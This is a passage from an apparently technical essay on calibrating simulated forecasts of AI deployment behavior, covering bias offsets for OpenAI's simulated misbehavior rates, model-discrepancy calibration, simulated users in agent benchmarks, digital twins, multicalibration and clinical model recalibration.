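The correction works very well for harassment. The simulation had predicted a little over half of the real rate both times, and did so again for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the prediction by 1.87 reduces the error from 1.74x to 1.08x.

For violent wrongdoing, the same procedure makes an exact forecast wrong. The realized rate had been 1.38 times the forecast for GPT-5.1 and 4.02 times the forecast for GPT-5.2, so the correction multiplies the next release's forecast by 2.35, raising it from 15.9 to 37.4, when the realized rate was 15.9. The simulation's forecasts had been too low both times, but by such different amounts that the average was little help in predicting the next release.

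The correction improves the forecasts for four of the nine categories and worsens them for the other five, though only slightly for extremism. If extremism is left out, as in the earlier comparisons, the typical error rises from 1.3x to 1.5x.

A simple model shows when a correction of this kind should help. Suppose the logarithm of realized divided by forecast is $b + u$ in each release, where $b$ is the category's constant bias and $u$ varies independently between releases with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Without a correction, the expected squared error of the next forecast is $b^2 + \sigma^2$. Subtracting the average error of $k$ past releases removes $b$, but it also brings in the random part of that average, so the expected squared error becomes $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/k$. The correction helps when

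$$b^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

With two past releases, the square of the constant bias has to exceed half the variance between releases. With ten, a tenth is enough.

Two releases are also too few to check this condition. For violent wrongdoing, the two past ratios give estimates of about 0.45 for $b^2$ and 0.29 for $\sigma^2/2$. A developer who used them would have applied the harmful correction.

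Some of the variation between releases is sampling noise. The simulation predicted a self-harm rate of 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. If it replayed all of the roughly 200,000 conversations available from GPT-5.1, this prediction came from about two flagged replies. One more or one fewer would have considerably changed the ratio of 3.85, and therefore the correction for GPT-5.4. A larger replay would reduce this noise but not any real change in the bias.

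The three releases together provide little evidence of stable biases in individual categories. Across the eight categories excluding extremism, each category's average log error accounts for 39% of the squared log error. Averages of three releases would account for a third of it even if the errors had no constant part. Harassment is the exception, at over 99%, but it is the most stable of the eight categories, so its high figure is partly due to chance.

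A developer could instead use a single multiplier for all categories, which averages out more noise. Across the eight categories, the multiplier from the first two releases is 1.44. Applying it to GPT-5.4 turns forecasts that were too low by an average factor of 1.2 into forecasts that are too high by the same factor, and the typical error stays at 1.3x. With extremism included, the correction reduces the typical error from 1.48x to 1.41x, but the simulated rates for extremism seem to come from only a few flagged replies.

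Any offset is also specific to the simulation that produced it. If the simulation changes, as OpenAI's did between its March and April forecasts for GPT-5.4, the developer has to rerun the old forecasts with the new simulation before using them to estimate an offset. Otherwise the offset may correct for an error that no longer exists.

### How comparisons cancel constant bias

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a study of simulated opinion surveys, had enough data to measure the constant part directly. It asked six language models to answer 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries. The real answers came from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. The error is the difference between the simulated and real shares of people who choose a given answer.

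Zerhoudi splits the error of simulator $s$ on question $q$, country $c$ and answer option $o$ as follows:

$$e_{s,q,c,o} = a_{q,o} + p_{q,c,o} + m_{s,q,c,o}.$$

Here $a$ is the same for every simulator and country, $p$ is shared by the simulators but differs between countries, and $m$ is specific to one simulator. If all six simulators overestimate support for a policy by 10 percentage points everywhere, and by another 5 points in Japan, the 10 points belong to $a$ and, roughly speaking, the 5 points belong to $p$.

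The simulators shared 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. The constant error $a$ therefore accounts for about 38% of the total, $p$ for 21%, and $m$ for 42%.

To test whether the constant part of the error could be used to correct forecasts, Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate an offset for each answer, then subtracted it from the forecasts for the other five. The mean absolute error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Offsets from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6 points, so the correction depended on data for the right question rather than on a general tendency of the simulators.

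The benefit also depended on how constant the errors were. Zerhoudi sorted the questions into thirds by the share of error in the seven calibration countries that was the same in all of them:

| Constant share of error in calibration countries | Reduction in error in the other countries |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.019 |
| 0.62 | 0.052 |
| 0.86 | 0.123 |

A developer could do the same with categories of misbehavior and correct only those with stable past errors. However, Zerhoudi could average over seven countries, whereas OpenAI had two earlier releases with forecasts. The survey task was also easier because the simulators and questions stayed the same and only the country was new. A new AI model changes the system the developer is trying to forecast. The survey answers also already existed, so the study doesn't show how well the correction would work on a survey that nobody had run yet.

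Comparing two countries removes the constant error without any human data. Averaged over the simulators, the error for one country is $a + p_1$ and for another $a + p_2$, so the error in the difference between them is

$$(a + p_1) - (a + p_2) = p_1 - p_2.$$

Comparing estimates for two countries cancels the error they share and combines the rest. If the simulators overstate support by 15 points in one country and by 10 in the other, the estimated difference between the countries is off by 5 points. If they overstate it by 15 points in one and understate it by 10 in the other, the difference is off by 25, a larger error than in either estimate alone.

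Comparisons are more accurate only when the constant part is large enough. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are independent and each has variance $v$, their difference has variance $2v$. The squared error for a single country averages $A + v$, where $A$ is the average of $a^2$, so the comparison has the smaller error when $A > v$. In Zerhoudi's data, $A$ is about 65% of the simulators' shared error and $v$ about 35%. The squared error for a comparison should therefore be about 70% of that for a single country, and the typical error about a sixth smaller. The observed mean absolute error was 0.199 for single countries and 0.166 for comparisons, close to this prediction.

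Simulators that are all wrong by the same amount agree perfectly, so agreement between them doesn't reveal a shared error. Zerhoudi used disagreement among the six simulators to flag estimates that were off by more than 10 percentage points. When one such estimate was paired at random with a more accurate one, disagreement was higher for the less accurate estimate 87% of the time in comparisons between countries, but only 71% of the time for single countries. More runs don't help much either, because sampling variance made up at most 9% of any simulator's squared error in a secondary analysis of questions with ordered answers. If several test scores lead a developer to the same forecast, they might also share an error, especially if the tests use the same grader.

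The same cancellation can improve a deployment forecast. Instead of using the new model's simulated rate directly, the developer multiplies the old model's real rate by the simulated change:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{old real rate} \times \frac{\text{new simulated rate}}{\text{old simulated rate}}.$$

If the simulation is too low by the same factor for both models, the factor cancels in the ratio of their simulated rates. For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 had a real rate of 24.9 and a simulated rate of 26.2, while GPT-5.4 had a simulated rate of 15.9. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is $24.9 \times 15.9 / 26.2 = 15.1$, close to the realized 15.9. This method avoids the harmful multiplier of 2.35 because it uses the simulation's current bias, not its average past bias.

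For the eight categories, this method gives the following typical errors:

| Release | Simulated rate used directly | Old real rate × simulated change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2x | 1.9x |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| All three | 1.6x | 1.5x |

The improvement is modest, and across the three releases the method is about as accurate as assuming no change from the previous model. It can still fail badly when the two simulated rates have different errors. For GPT-5.2, it forecast a rate of 8.3 for violent wrongdoing, but the realized rate was 24.9. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 carries the same risk.

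### Tuning a simulator that has the wrong structure

All these corrections adjust a forecast after the simulator has produced it. A developer can also tune the simulator itself, for example by changing how it imitates tools, until its output matches past outcomes. Engineers and climate scientists have long done this with computer models, and they call it calibration too. They have found that a tuned simulator can fit the data well and still represent the causes incorrectly.

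In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that allows for errors in the simulator's structure. In its simplest form,

$$z(x) = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $z(x)$ is the measurement under conditions $x$, $\eta(x, \theta)$ is the simulator's output with its parameters set to $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The new term $\delta(x)$ is the model discrepancy, the difference from reality that remains even with the best parameter values. It can vary with the conditions, whereas an offset correction assumes that it is a constant.

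Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. They describe their prior beliefs about $\delta$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that can, for instance, give smooth curves more weight than jagged ones. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that without $\delta$, calibration adjusts the parameters to make the simulator fit even if its structure is wrong, which often biases the parameters.

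Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) demonstrate the problem with a simple machine that converts effort $x$ into work. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort, $\eta = \theta x$. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the real machine also loses some work to friction, so its output is

$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

The value of $\theta$ that fits best depends on where the measurements lie. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports that with unlimited data, fitting without a discrepancy term gives 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. None of these is the true value. More data reduces the standard error but does not correct the estimate. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate was 0.562 with a standard error of 0.029 from 11 measurements, and 0.571 with a standard error of 0.012 from 91.

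The next table uses the fitted value of 0.565 to predict the machine's output, both within the range of the data and beyond it.

| Effort | Real output | Predicted output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −9% |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | +13% |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | +74% |

The predictions are acceptable at the efforts where measurements were taken and get worse at higher efforts. Setting the efficiency to its true value of 0.65 would not fix this, because the simulator would then predict 3.90 for an effort of 6, which is 30% too high. The simulator also needs to account for friction.

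O'Hagan's second example shows how badly a fit to early data can mislead. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Its temperature peaks at 12.2 at time 2.2. Fitting an imperfect simulator to 91 measurements taken before time 1 gives a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0 and an initial heating rate of 10.6, when the true rate is 10. Fitting it to measurements between times 0.4 and 4 gives a nearly correct peak of 11.9 but a worse estimate of the heating rate, 12.8.

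### What the discrepancy term can't determine

Adding a discrepancy term with a Gaussian process solves part of the problem. In the machine example, predictions within the range of the measurements become accurate and improve with more data. The efficiency estimate reflects its uncertainty better, but it still misses the true value, and more measurements don't make it more precise. More measurements between 0 and 4 also don't improve predictions for an effort of 6.

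This is because the data determine only the sum of $\eta$ and $\delta$. At an effort of 2, the machine produces 1.18 units of work. An efficiency of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.18 gives this result, and so does an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12. For any efficiency, some discrepancy fits the data at every level of effort, so even perfect measurements can't show which efficiency is correct. Statisticians call such a parameter non-identifiable. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that prior assumptions about the discrepancy can therefore keep influencing the estimated parameters no matter how much data researchers collect.

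The remedy is to use prior knowledge of the discrepancy. In the machine, friction causes no loss at zero effort, and the losses grow with effort. O'Hagan therefore requires the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true parameter only with realistic assumptions of this kind. To predict outside the range of the data, they would also need to know how the discrepancy behaves there, which O'Hagan calls seriously challenging.

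A different kind of assumption can also make the parameter identifiable. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) builds on a method that fixes the average discrepancy, evaluated at the true parameter values, over chosen ranges of conditions, with one range for each parameter. If researchers know nothing about the average, the suggested default is zero. For the machine, setting the average discrepancy between efforts of 0 and 4 to zero gives an efficiency of 0.575. Getting 0.65 requires knowing that the average discrepancy is about −0.15. The constraint guarantees a unique answer, but the accuracy of that answer depends on the accuracy of the assumed average.

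Li and Xiong add a further term for nonlinear effects of the parameters and test their method on mirrors used in chip manufacturing. They report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in the training data, and much better results than existing calibration methods. So extrapolation can work when the assumptions suit the system, but the mirror results are no evidence that the assumptions a developer would need for language models hold.

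Other approaches reduce the confusion between parameters and discrepancy. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* recommends calibrating with several outputs or operating conditions, because a parameter should affect them consistently. Researchers can also fit the parts separately, which *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, from an online textbook, calls modularization. They first build a fast approximation of the simulator using only simulator runs, then use field data to estimate the parameters and the discrepancy. This prevents the approximation from distorting the simulator's behavior to make the overall fit look better. In deployment simulation, a comparable precaution is to replay the old model on its own traffic and fix the environment error first, since tuning only the final rate could leave two large errors that cancel.

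The harassment figures from the first section have the same problem as the machine example. The share of turns with hard prompts corresponds to the parameter, and harassment in all other conversations corresponds to the discrepancy. Grading more of GPT-5.1's traffic would give a more precise estimate of the total rate, but it would not show how much of that rate comes from hard prompts and how much from other conversations.

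Neither quantity can be negative, which narrows the possibilities a little. If the next model fails half as often on the hard prompts and behaves as before elsewhere, its harassment rate cannot rise and can fall by at most half. To narrow them further, the developer has to measure one of the two unknowns separately, for example by having people estimate what share of real prompts is as hard as those in the test.

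Even then, the forecast assumes that ordinary conversations will produce as much harassment with the new model as with the old one. The developer can't confirm this from GPT-5.1's traffic, but can test it before release by replaying ordinary conversations with the new model.

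## Errors for individual users, tasks and groups after calibration

A forecast that matches the average failure rate can still be wrong for every user. Suppose an AI agent fails on 2% of requests from new customers and 18% of requests from returning ones, and each group makes half of all requests. The developer forecast 18% for new customers and 2% for returning ones. The average forecast and the average failure rate are both 10%, so an offset correction would change nothing, yet the forecast for each group is off by 16 percentage points. If the developer assigned staff to double-check requests from the group with the higher forecast, they would check new customers' requests, which fail less often.

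The developer couldn't detect the error from the total alone, but separate results for the two groups would give a calibration slope of −1, and the developer could then correct the forecasts by swapping them.

### What a total can't reveal

The total failure rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of requests. A developer who knows only the total and the shares has one equation, which can't determine two unknown rates. This is an ecological inference problem, in which statisticians try to infer the behavior of individuals or groups from totals. When each group makes half of all requests and the total is 10%, the rate for new customers could be anything from 0% to 20%. More data on the total would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

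An overall failure rate constrains the rates of small groups the least. If new customers made 90% of requests, returning customers made the rest, and 10% of all requests failed, the failure rate for new customers would have to be between 0% and 11.1%, but the rate for returning customers could be anything from 0% to 100%.

A change in the mix of customers can be used to estimate each group's failure rate only if those rates stay the same. Suppose 10% of requests fail in a week when new customers make half of them, and 6% fail in a week when new customers make 75%. Solving the two equations gives failure rates of 2% for new customers and 18% for the others. But if requests were easier in the second week, both groups could have failed at 10% and then at 6%, and the totals would be identical. Rates can also differ between places, as in a famous example that the sociologist William Robinson gave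 in 1950 from US census data. States with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for simulated people. If a simulation reproduces the distribution of a population's answers, shuffling those answers among the simulated people leaves the distribution unchanged but destroys any information about who would give which answer. Researchers can detect this only by comparing simulated and real results person by person, or at least group by group.

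### Simulated users of AI agents

Developers often test customer-service agents by having a language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, the simulated customer has instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard. The agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state and gives the customer the required information.

Two research teams gave these tasks to people as well. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people in the United States. The participants were also playing a role, so neither study measured real deployment.

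| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18, retail | 165, retail and airline |
| Basis for task difficulty | Five runs with a simulated user | Average over all simulated users |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |

Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks into six levels, from those on which the agent failed all five simulated runs to those on which it passed all five, and chose three tasks from each level. They then calculated an expected calibration error (ECE),

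$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the conversations with people. The absolute values prevent errors in opposite directions from canceling out.

For US participants the error was 15.1 points, although the overall simulated and human success rates differed by only 4.8 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Multiplying every simulated rate by 0.904 would make the overall averages match. But the forecast for the hardest tasks would still be zero, and the 60% forecast would become 54%, 15 points too high.

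Part of the underestimate on the hardest tasks comes from the study's design. A forecast of zero can't be too high, so any error is an underestimate. The forecasts also rest on only five runs per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time, so selecting tasks with five failures includes some that the agent failed by chance. Rerunning the simulation on the selected tasks would show how much of the 30.8-point gap remains.

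Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulated users made the agent look better than human users did. They attribute this to simulated users being too cooperative. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's. In one task, returning an air purifier, GPT-4o gave full details in complete sentences and finished in three turns. The person gave a name and ZIP code, didn't know which order it was, and took eight turns. With four models specially trained to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with human users. Zhou and colleagues think this is because these models were bad at following the task instructions, not because they were more realistic.

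The two studies therefore agree that simulation usually overestimates success on average. They seem to disagree about the hardest tasks, and their definitions of difficulty could explain much of this. Zhou and colleagues averaged success over all the simulated users, so the forecast for the hardest tasks isn't fixed at zero for any one of them. Other differences could matter too:

- The agents were different, and GPT-5.2 may cope better than GPT-4o with a vague or impatient customer.
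- Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that passed an automated check of how well the participant had played the role, which probably removed some failures that participants had caused. In a sample of failed conversations with people, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62.2%.
- Flawed tasks can hide the effect of the user. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. On such tasks, simulated and real customers would get the same result however differently they behaved.

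Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the relative importance of each is unknown.

Success rates also differed between groups within the US. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated rate of 50.0% is 0.6 points too low for the Standard American English speakers and 10.6 points too high for the AAVE speakers. Lowering it to the US average of 45.2% would make it 5.4 points too low for the first group and still 5.8 points too high for the second. The difference between the two groups remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences in success between countries were smaller and not significant.

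Comparing calibration errors between small groups needs more care, because the errors are calculated from absolute differences, so random variation increases them. A group of 40 people who each complete four tasks provides about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With that few, chance alone would produce an error of around 8 points, even if the simulation were perfect. Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of error directly by comparing three separate groups of people on the same tasks, and found an error of 8.1 points. GPT-4o's error as a simulated user was 9.6 points, only slightly more than the error between groups of people, while GPT-5.1's was 17.2.

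When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write instructions, such as telling the simulated user to reveal information gradually and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the simulated user became less polite, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

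An accurate forecast of the benchmark's score could still be a poor forecast of a particular user's experience. When τ-bench scored a conversation as a failure, people considered it successful 70.6% of the time. When it scored a conversation as a success, people considered it a failure or only a partial success a third of the time.

### Accurate totals, inaccurate products

The same pattern appears in simulations that don't involve language models. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested a simulator of how a retailer's stock responds to a new ordering policy. The simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates what the policy would have ordered and how much stock would have arrived. The retailer needs to know the total because its warehouses can process only a limited amount each week.

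The average error in total arriving stock was 13.2% for a year-long deployment with about 20,000 products and 11.8% for a three-month deployment with about 100,000. For the year-long deployment, the researchers also compared real and simulated values for each product in each week:

| Quantity | Calibration slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70–0.71 | 0.24 |
| Arriving stock | 0.67 | 0.47 |
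| Inventory | 0.90–0.91 | 0.81 |
| Sales | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92 |

If the simulator had overstated every product's arriving stock by the same proportion, a slope of 0.67 would mean that the total was 49% too high. The error in the total was only about 13%, so errors for different products must have partly canceled out. The researchers suggest that practical constraints changed some orders after the policy made them, but they did not confirm this.

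The $R^2$ values make the product-level forecasts look better than they are, because the researchers forced the fitted line through zero and measured $R^2$ against a forecast of zero instead of the average. If three products receive 9, 10 and 11 units and the simulator predicts 10 for each, this version of $R^2$ is 0.99, even though the simulator predicts no difference between the products. The usual version would be 0.

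Amazon's researchers then trained a forecasting model on the simulator's output and used real results to correct its forecasts. After the first four weeks, they fitted a new intercept and slope each week to all the results so far. The table shows the average percentage error before and after this correction. One method forecasts the total directly, and the other adds up forecasts for individual products.

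| Deployment and method | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long, total | 13.3 → 11.8 | 11.7 → 11.2 | 13.2 → 13.1 | 14.8 → 14.8 |
| Year-long, sum of products | 13.4 → 13.5 | 13.3 → 12.4 | 13.4 → 12.3 | 13.4 → 11.2 |
| Three-month, total | 12.7 → 12.6 | 15.3 → 13.0 | 9.4 → 6.9 | 11.5 → 9.7 |
| Three-month, sum of products | 16.4 → 19.6 | 17.7 → 21.3 | 20.1 → 18.2 | 19.4 → 14.4 |

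The correction reduced the error in 12 of 16 cases and increased it in three. Many of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The largest improvement in the direct forecasts was from 9.4% to 6.9%, but the 95% intervals extend nearly four points on each side of the first figure and three on each side of the second. Since the correction uses only totals, it can't show which products the simulator gets wrong. This may not matter for planning warehouse capacity, but someone predicting whether a particular product will run out would need a different correction.

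### Digital twins and the people they imitate

Zerhoudi's study of simulated surveys compared answers for whole countries. Digital twins allow a stricter test because researchers can compare each twin with the person it simulates. A digital twin here is a language model that receives one real person's earlier answers and predicts that person's answers to new questions.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. They examined 12 experiments that compared two conditions, such as two wordings of the same choice. A twin could appear to match its human counterpart simply because both respond to the wording as most people do. To prevent this, they subtracted the average answer in each condition before calculating the correlation:

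$$\rho_T = \operatorname{Corr}\bigl(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T],\; \hat Y - \mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid T]\bigr),$$

where $Y$ is the person's answer, $\hat Y$ the twin's, and $T$ the condition. Four of the experiments show how little the average effect and the individual correlation have to do with each other. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Individual correlation |
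|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the framing experiment, the twins come fairly close to the average effect but do not help predict which people will give higher answers than others in the same condition. The median correlation is 0.028, and the highest is from an experiment where the twins' average effect has the wrong sign.

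These correlations also limit how much human data the twins can replace. In prediction-powered inference, a correlation of $\rho$ reduces the variance of an estimated average by a fraction of at most $\rho^2$. The highest correlation, 0.260, would therefore reduce the variance by less than 7%, which is equivalent to recruiting about 7% more people.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' average answers differed from the participants' by 0.352 standard deviations. The researchers consider the twins' averages about as accurate as the average of a random sample of 10 people. The correlation between individual twins and their human counterparts averaged 0.20. With a correlation of that size, the best linear prediction of a person's answer from their twin's has a typical error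 only about 2% smaller than predicting the average for everyone.

Accuracy looks better, mostly because high scores are easy to get on this measure. Peng and colleagues defined it as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's range. Twins given all the personal data scored 0.748, twins given only demographic data scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

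Forecasts can also be equally accurate but differ in how well they correlate with people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins with only demographic data might answer 3 for both, while twins with full personal data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, so the two sets are equally accurate. Subtracting one point from 3 and 5 makes both answers right, but no offset can reduce the average error of the two 3s, whose average is already correct. Forecasts with a wrong average can therefore be more useful for calibration than forecasts with a correct one, if they rank people correctly.

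An earlier study of digital twins based on long interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. If most people strongly agree with some statements and disagree with others, a model that predicts only the typical answer to each question will correlate well with nearly everyone's answers. OpenAI's correlation of 0.91 across categories of misbehavior overstated predictive accuracy for the same reason.

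The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. A developer testing an agent with twins as simulated customers would therefore probably see too few unusual customers, and those may be the ones with whom the agent fails.

### Chance and correctable error

A forecast can be wrong about one case without being a bad forecast. If returning customers have an 18% chance of failure, most of their requests will still succeed, and no single success shows that 18% was too high. For an event with true probability $p$ and forecast $q$, the expected squared error is

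$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from chance and remains even when the forecast is perfect. Better forecasts can reduce only $(q-p)^2$. For the two groups of customers, the terms are:

| Forecast | Chance | Correctable error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% new, 2% returning | 0.0836 | 0.0256 | 0.1092 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.0836 | 0.0064 | 0.0900 |
| 2% new, 18% returning | 0.0836 | 0 | 0.0836 |

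Replacing the reversed forecasts with a flat 10% forecast removes three quarters of the correctable error. Using each group's exact rate removes all of it, but most of the original total error remains.

Whether a failure counts as chance depends on what the developer knows. Suppose the agent fails whenever a returning customer uses a discount code, and 18% of returning customers do. These failures look random until the developer records discount code use, which makes every one of them predictable.

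Language models also add randomness because they can give different replies to the same prompt. A developer can measure this by generating two replies to each prompt. If 18% of prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, both replies will fail on 18% of prompts. If every prompt has an independent 18% chance of failure each time, both will fail on only 3.2%. A test with one reply per prompt can't distinguish these cases, because the overall failure rate is the same. But in the first case the developer can look for what the failing prompts have in common, while in the second every prompt is equally likely to fail.

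People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers have compared the accuracy of digital twins with how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes. In the original Twin-2K-500 tests, twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the human figure, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. The human figure is a useful reference point, but a forecast can exceed it. Someone who answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise will repeat an answer 68% of the time, while a forecast that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

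The effect of a change on one person is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) shows that researchers can check simulated averages under each condition against real data, but not how the two outcomes are related within a person. Suppose an old model and its replacement each give harmful advice to 10% of users. The harmed users could be the same people, or the change could have protected 10% and harmed a different 10%. The averages would be the same in either case. Replaying the same conversation with both models would show which replies changed, but not what the user would have done after each one.

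### Multicalibration

A developer who has outcomes for individual cases can correct errors in many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed a method for this in 2018, which they called multicalibration. The developer lists the groups that matter, which may overlap, such as phone users, long conversations and requests in Spanish. For every group $g$ on the list and every forecast level $v$, the average outcome has to be within a tolerance $\alpha$ of the forecast:

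$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - q \mid g,\; q = v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

In terms of the four levels of agreement, this applies moderate calibration within every listed group, which is still less demanding than strong calibration.

In outline, the algorithm is:

1. Start with any forecast and round it to a limited number of levels.
2. For each group and forecast level, compare the average outcome with the forecast, ignoring combinations with very few cases.
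3. If a combination is off by more than $\alpha$, shift the forecast for those cases by the difference.
4. Repeat until no combination is off by more than $\alpha$.

The repetition is necessary because groups overlap. Raising the forecast for phone users also raises it for Spanish speakers on phones, which may make a correct forecast for Spanish speakers too high. The process still ends because each shift reduces the mean squared error by the share of cases it affects multiplied by the square of the gap, apart from small rounding effects. Since the error can't fall below zero, there can be at most $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)$ shifts if each affects at least a share $\gamma$ of cases. In the example with new and returning customers, two shifts of 16 points are enough.

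The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of English requests from phones and non-English requests from computers, and on 18% of English requests from computers and non-English requests from phones. If the four combinations are equally common, the failure rate is 10% for phone users, computer users, English speakers and speakers of other languages. A flat forecast of 10% is calibrated for all four of these groups but is off by 8 percentage points for every combination of device and language. The developer has to put the combinations on the list to find the error, and the number of combinations grows quickly as the developer adds characteristics. If the list is very large or open-ended, finding a miscalibrated group can be computationally difficult.

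The amount of data needed depends more on the size of the groups than on their number. In theory, doubling the number of groups only slightly increases the required sample, but measuring rare failures in small groups takes a lot of data. At GPT-5.4's harassment rate, finding 100 cases in a group that makes up 1% of traffic would take about 158,000 turns from that group, or nearly 16 million randomly chosen turns overall. OpenAI's sample of 700,000 conversations would contain about four cases from that group. Sampling more heavily from small groups would help if the developer can identify them before grading.

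The tolerance also needs to suit rare events. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a forecast of zero harassment would pass for any group with a rate below 1,000 per 100,000. A developer would have to use a relative tolerance, such as a factor of 1.5, and accept that many small groups have too little data to check. The developer should also test the final forecast on separate data, because repeated corrections can fit random variation in small groups instead of real differences.

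The developer often doesn't know which users belong to which group. Removing identifying details from the samples, as OpenAI does, protects users but makes it harder to check forecasts by age or dialect. Guessing dialect from the text would introduce errors. The outcome labels can be less accurate for some groups than others. If a grader overlooks more misbehavior in conversations in one dialect, multicalibration will match the forecast to the grader's count, so the forecast for those users will be below the true rate.

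## How medicine, weather forecasting and vehicle testing calibrate

Hospitals, drug regulators, weather services and car regulators used later outcomes to correct early measurements long before anyone tested language models. They use the same offsets, slopes and refits, and have had decades to learn which errors remain after these corrections.

### Clinical risk models

A clinical risk model uses what doctors know early about a patient, such as age or injury severity, to calculate the probability of a later event, such as pneumonia or death. Researchers fit the model to data from patients at one group of hospitals. Before another hospital uses it, statisticians compare the model's forecasts with what happened to that hospital's patients and update the model if they differ.

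Many of these models are logistic regressions, which *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* writes in the standard form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 X_1 + \cdots + \beta_p X_p,$$

where $p$ is the patient's risk, the $X$ values are the patient's characteristics, the $\beta$ coefficients are their weights, and $\alpha$ is the intercept. The whole right-hand side is the linear predictor, or LP. The hospital can update the model in three ways:

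1. **Intercept only:** $\text{LP}_{\text{new}} = a + \text{LP}$. This multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, $e^a$. The appendix to *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* explains that statisticians estimate $a$ by fitting a regression with one free parameter while holding the old linear predictor fixed.
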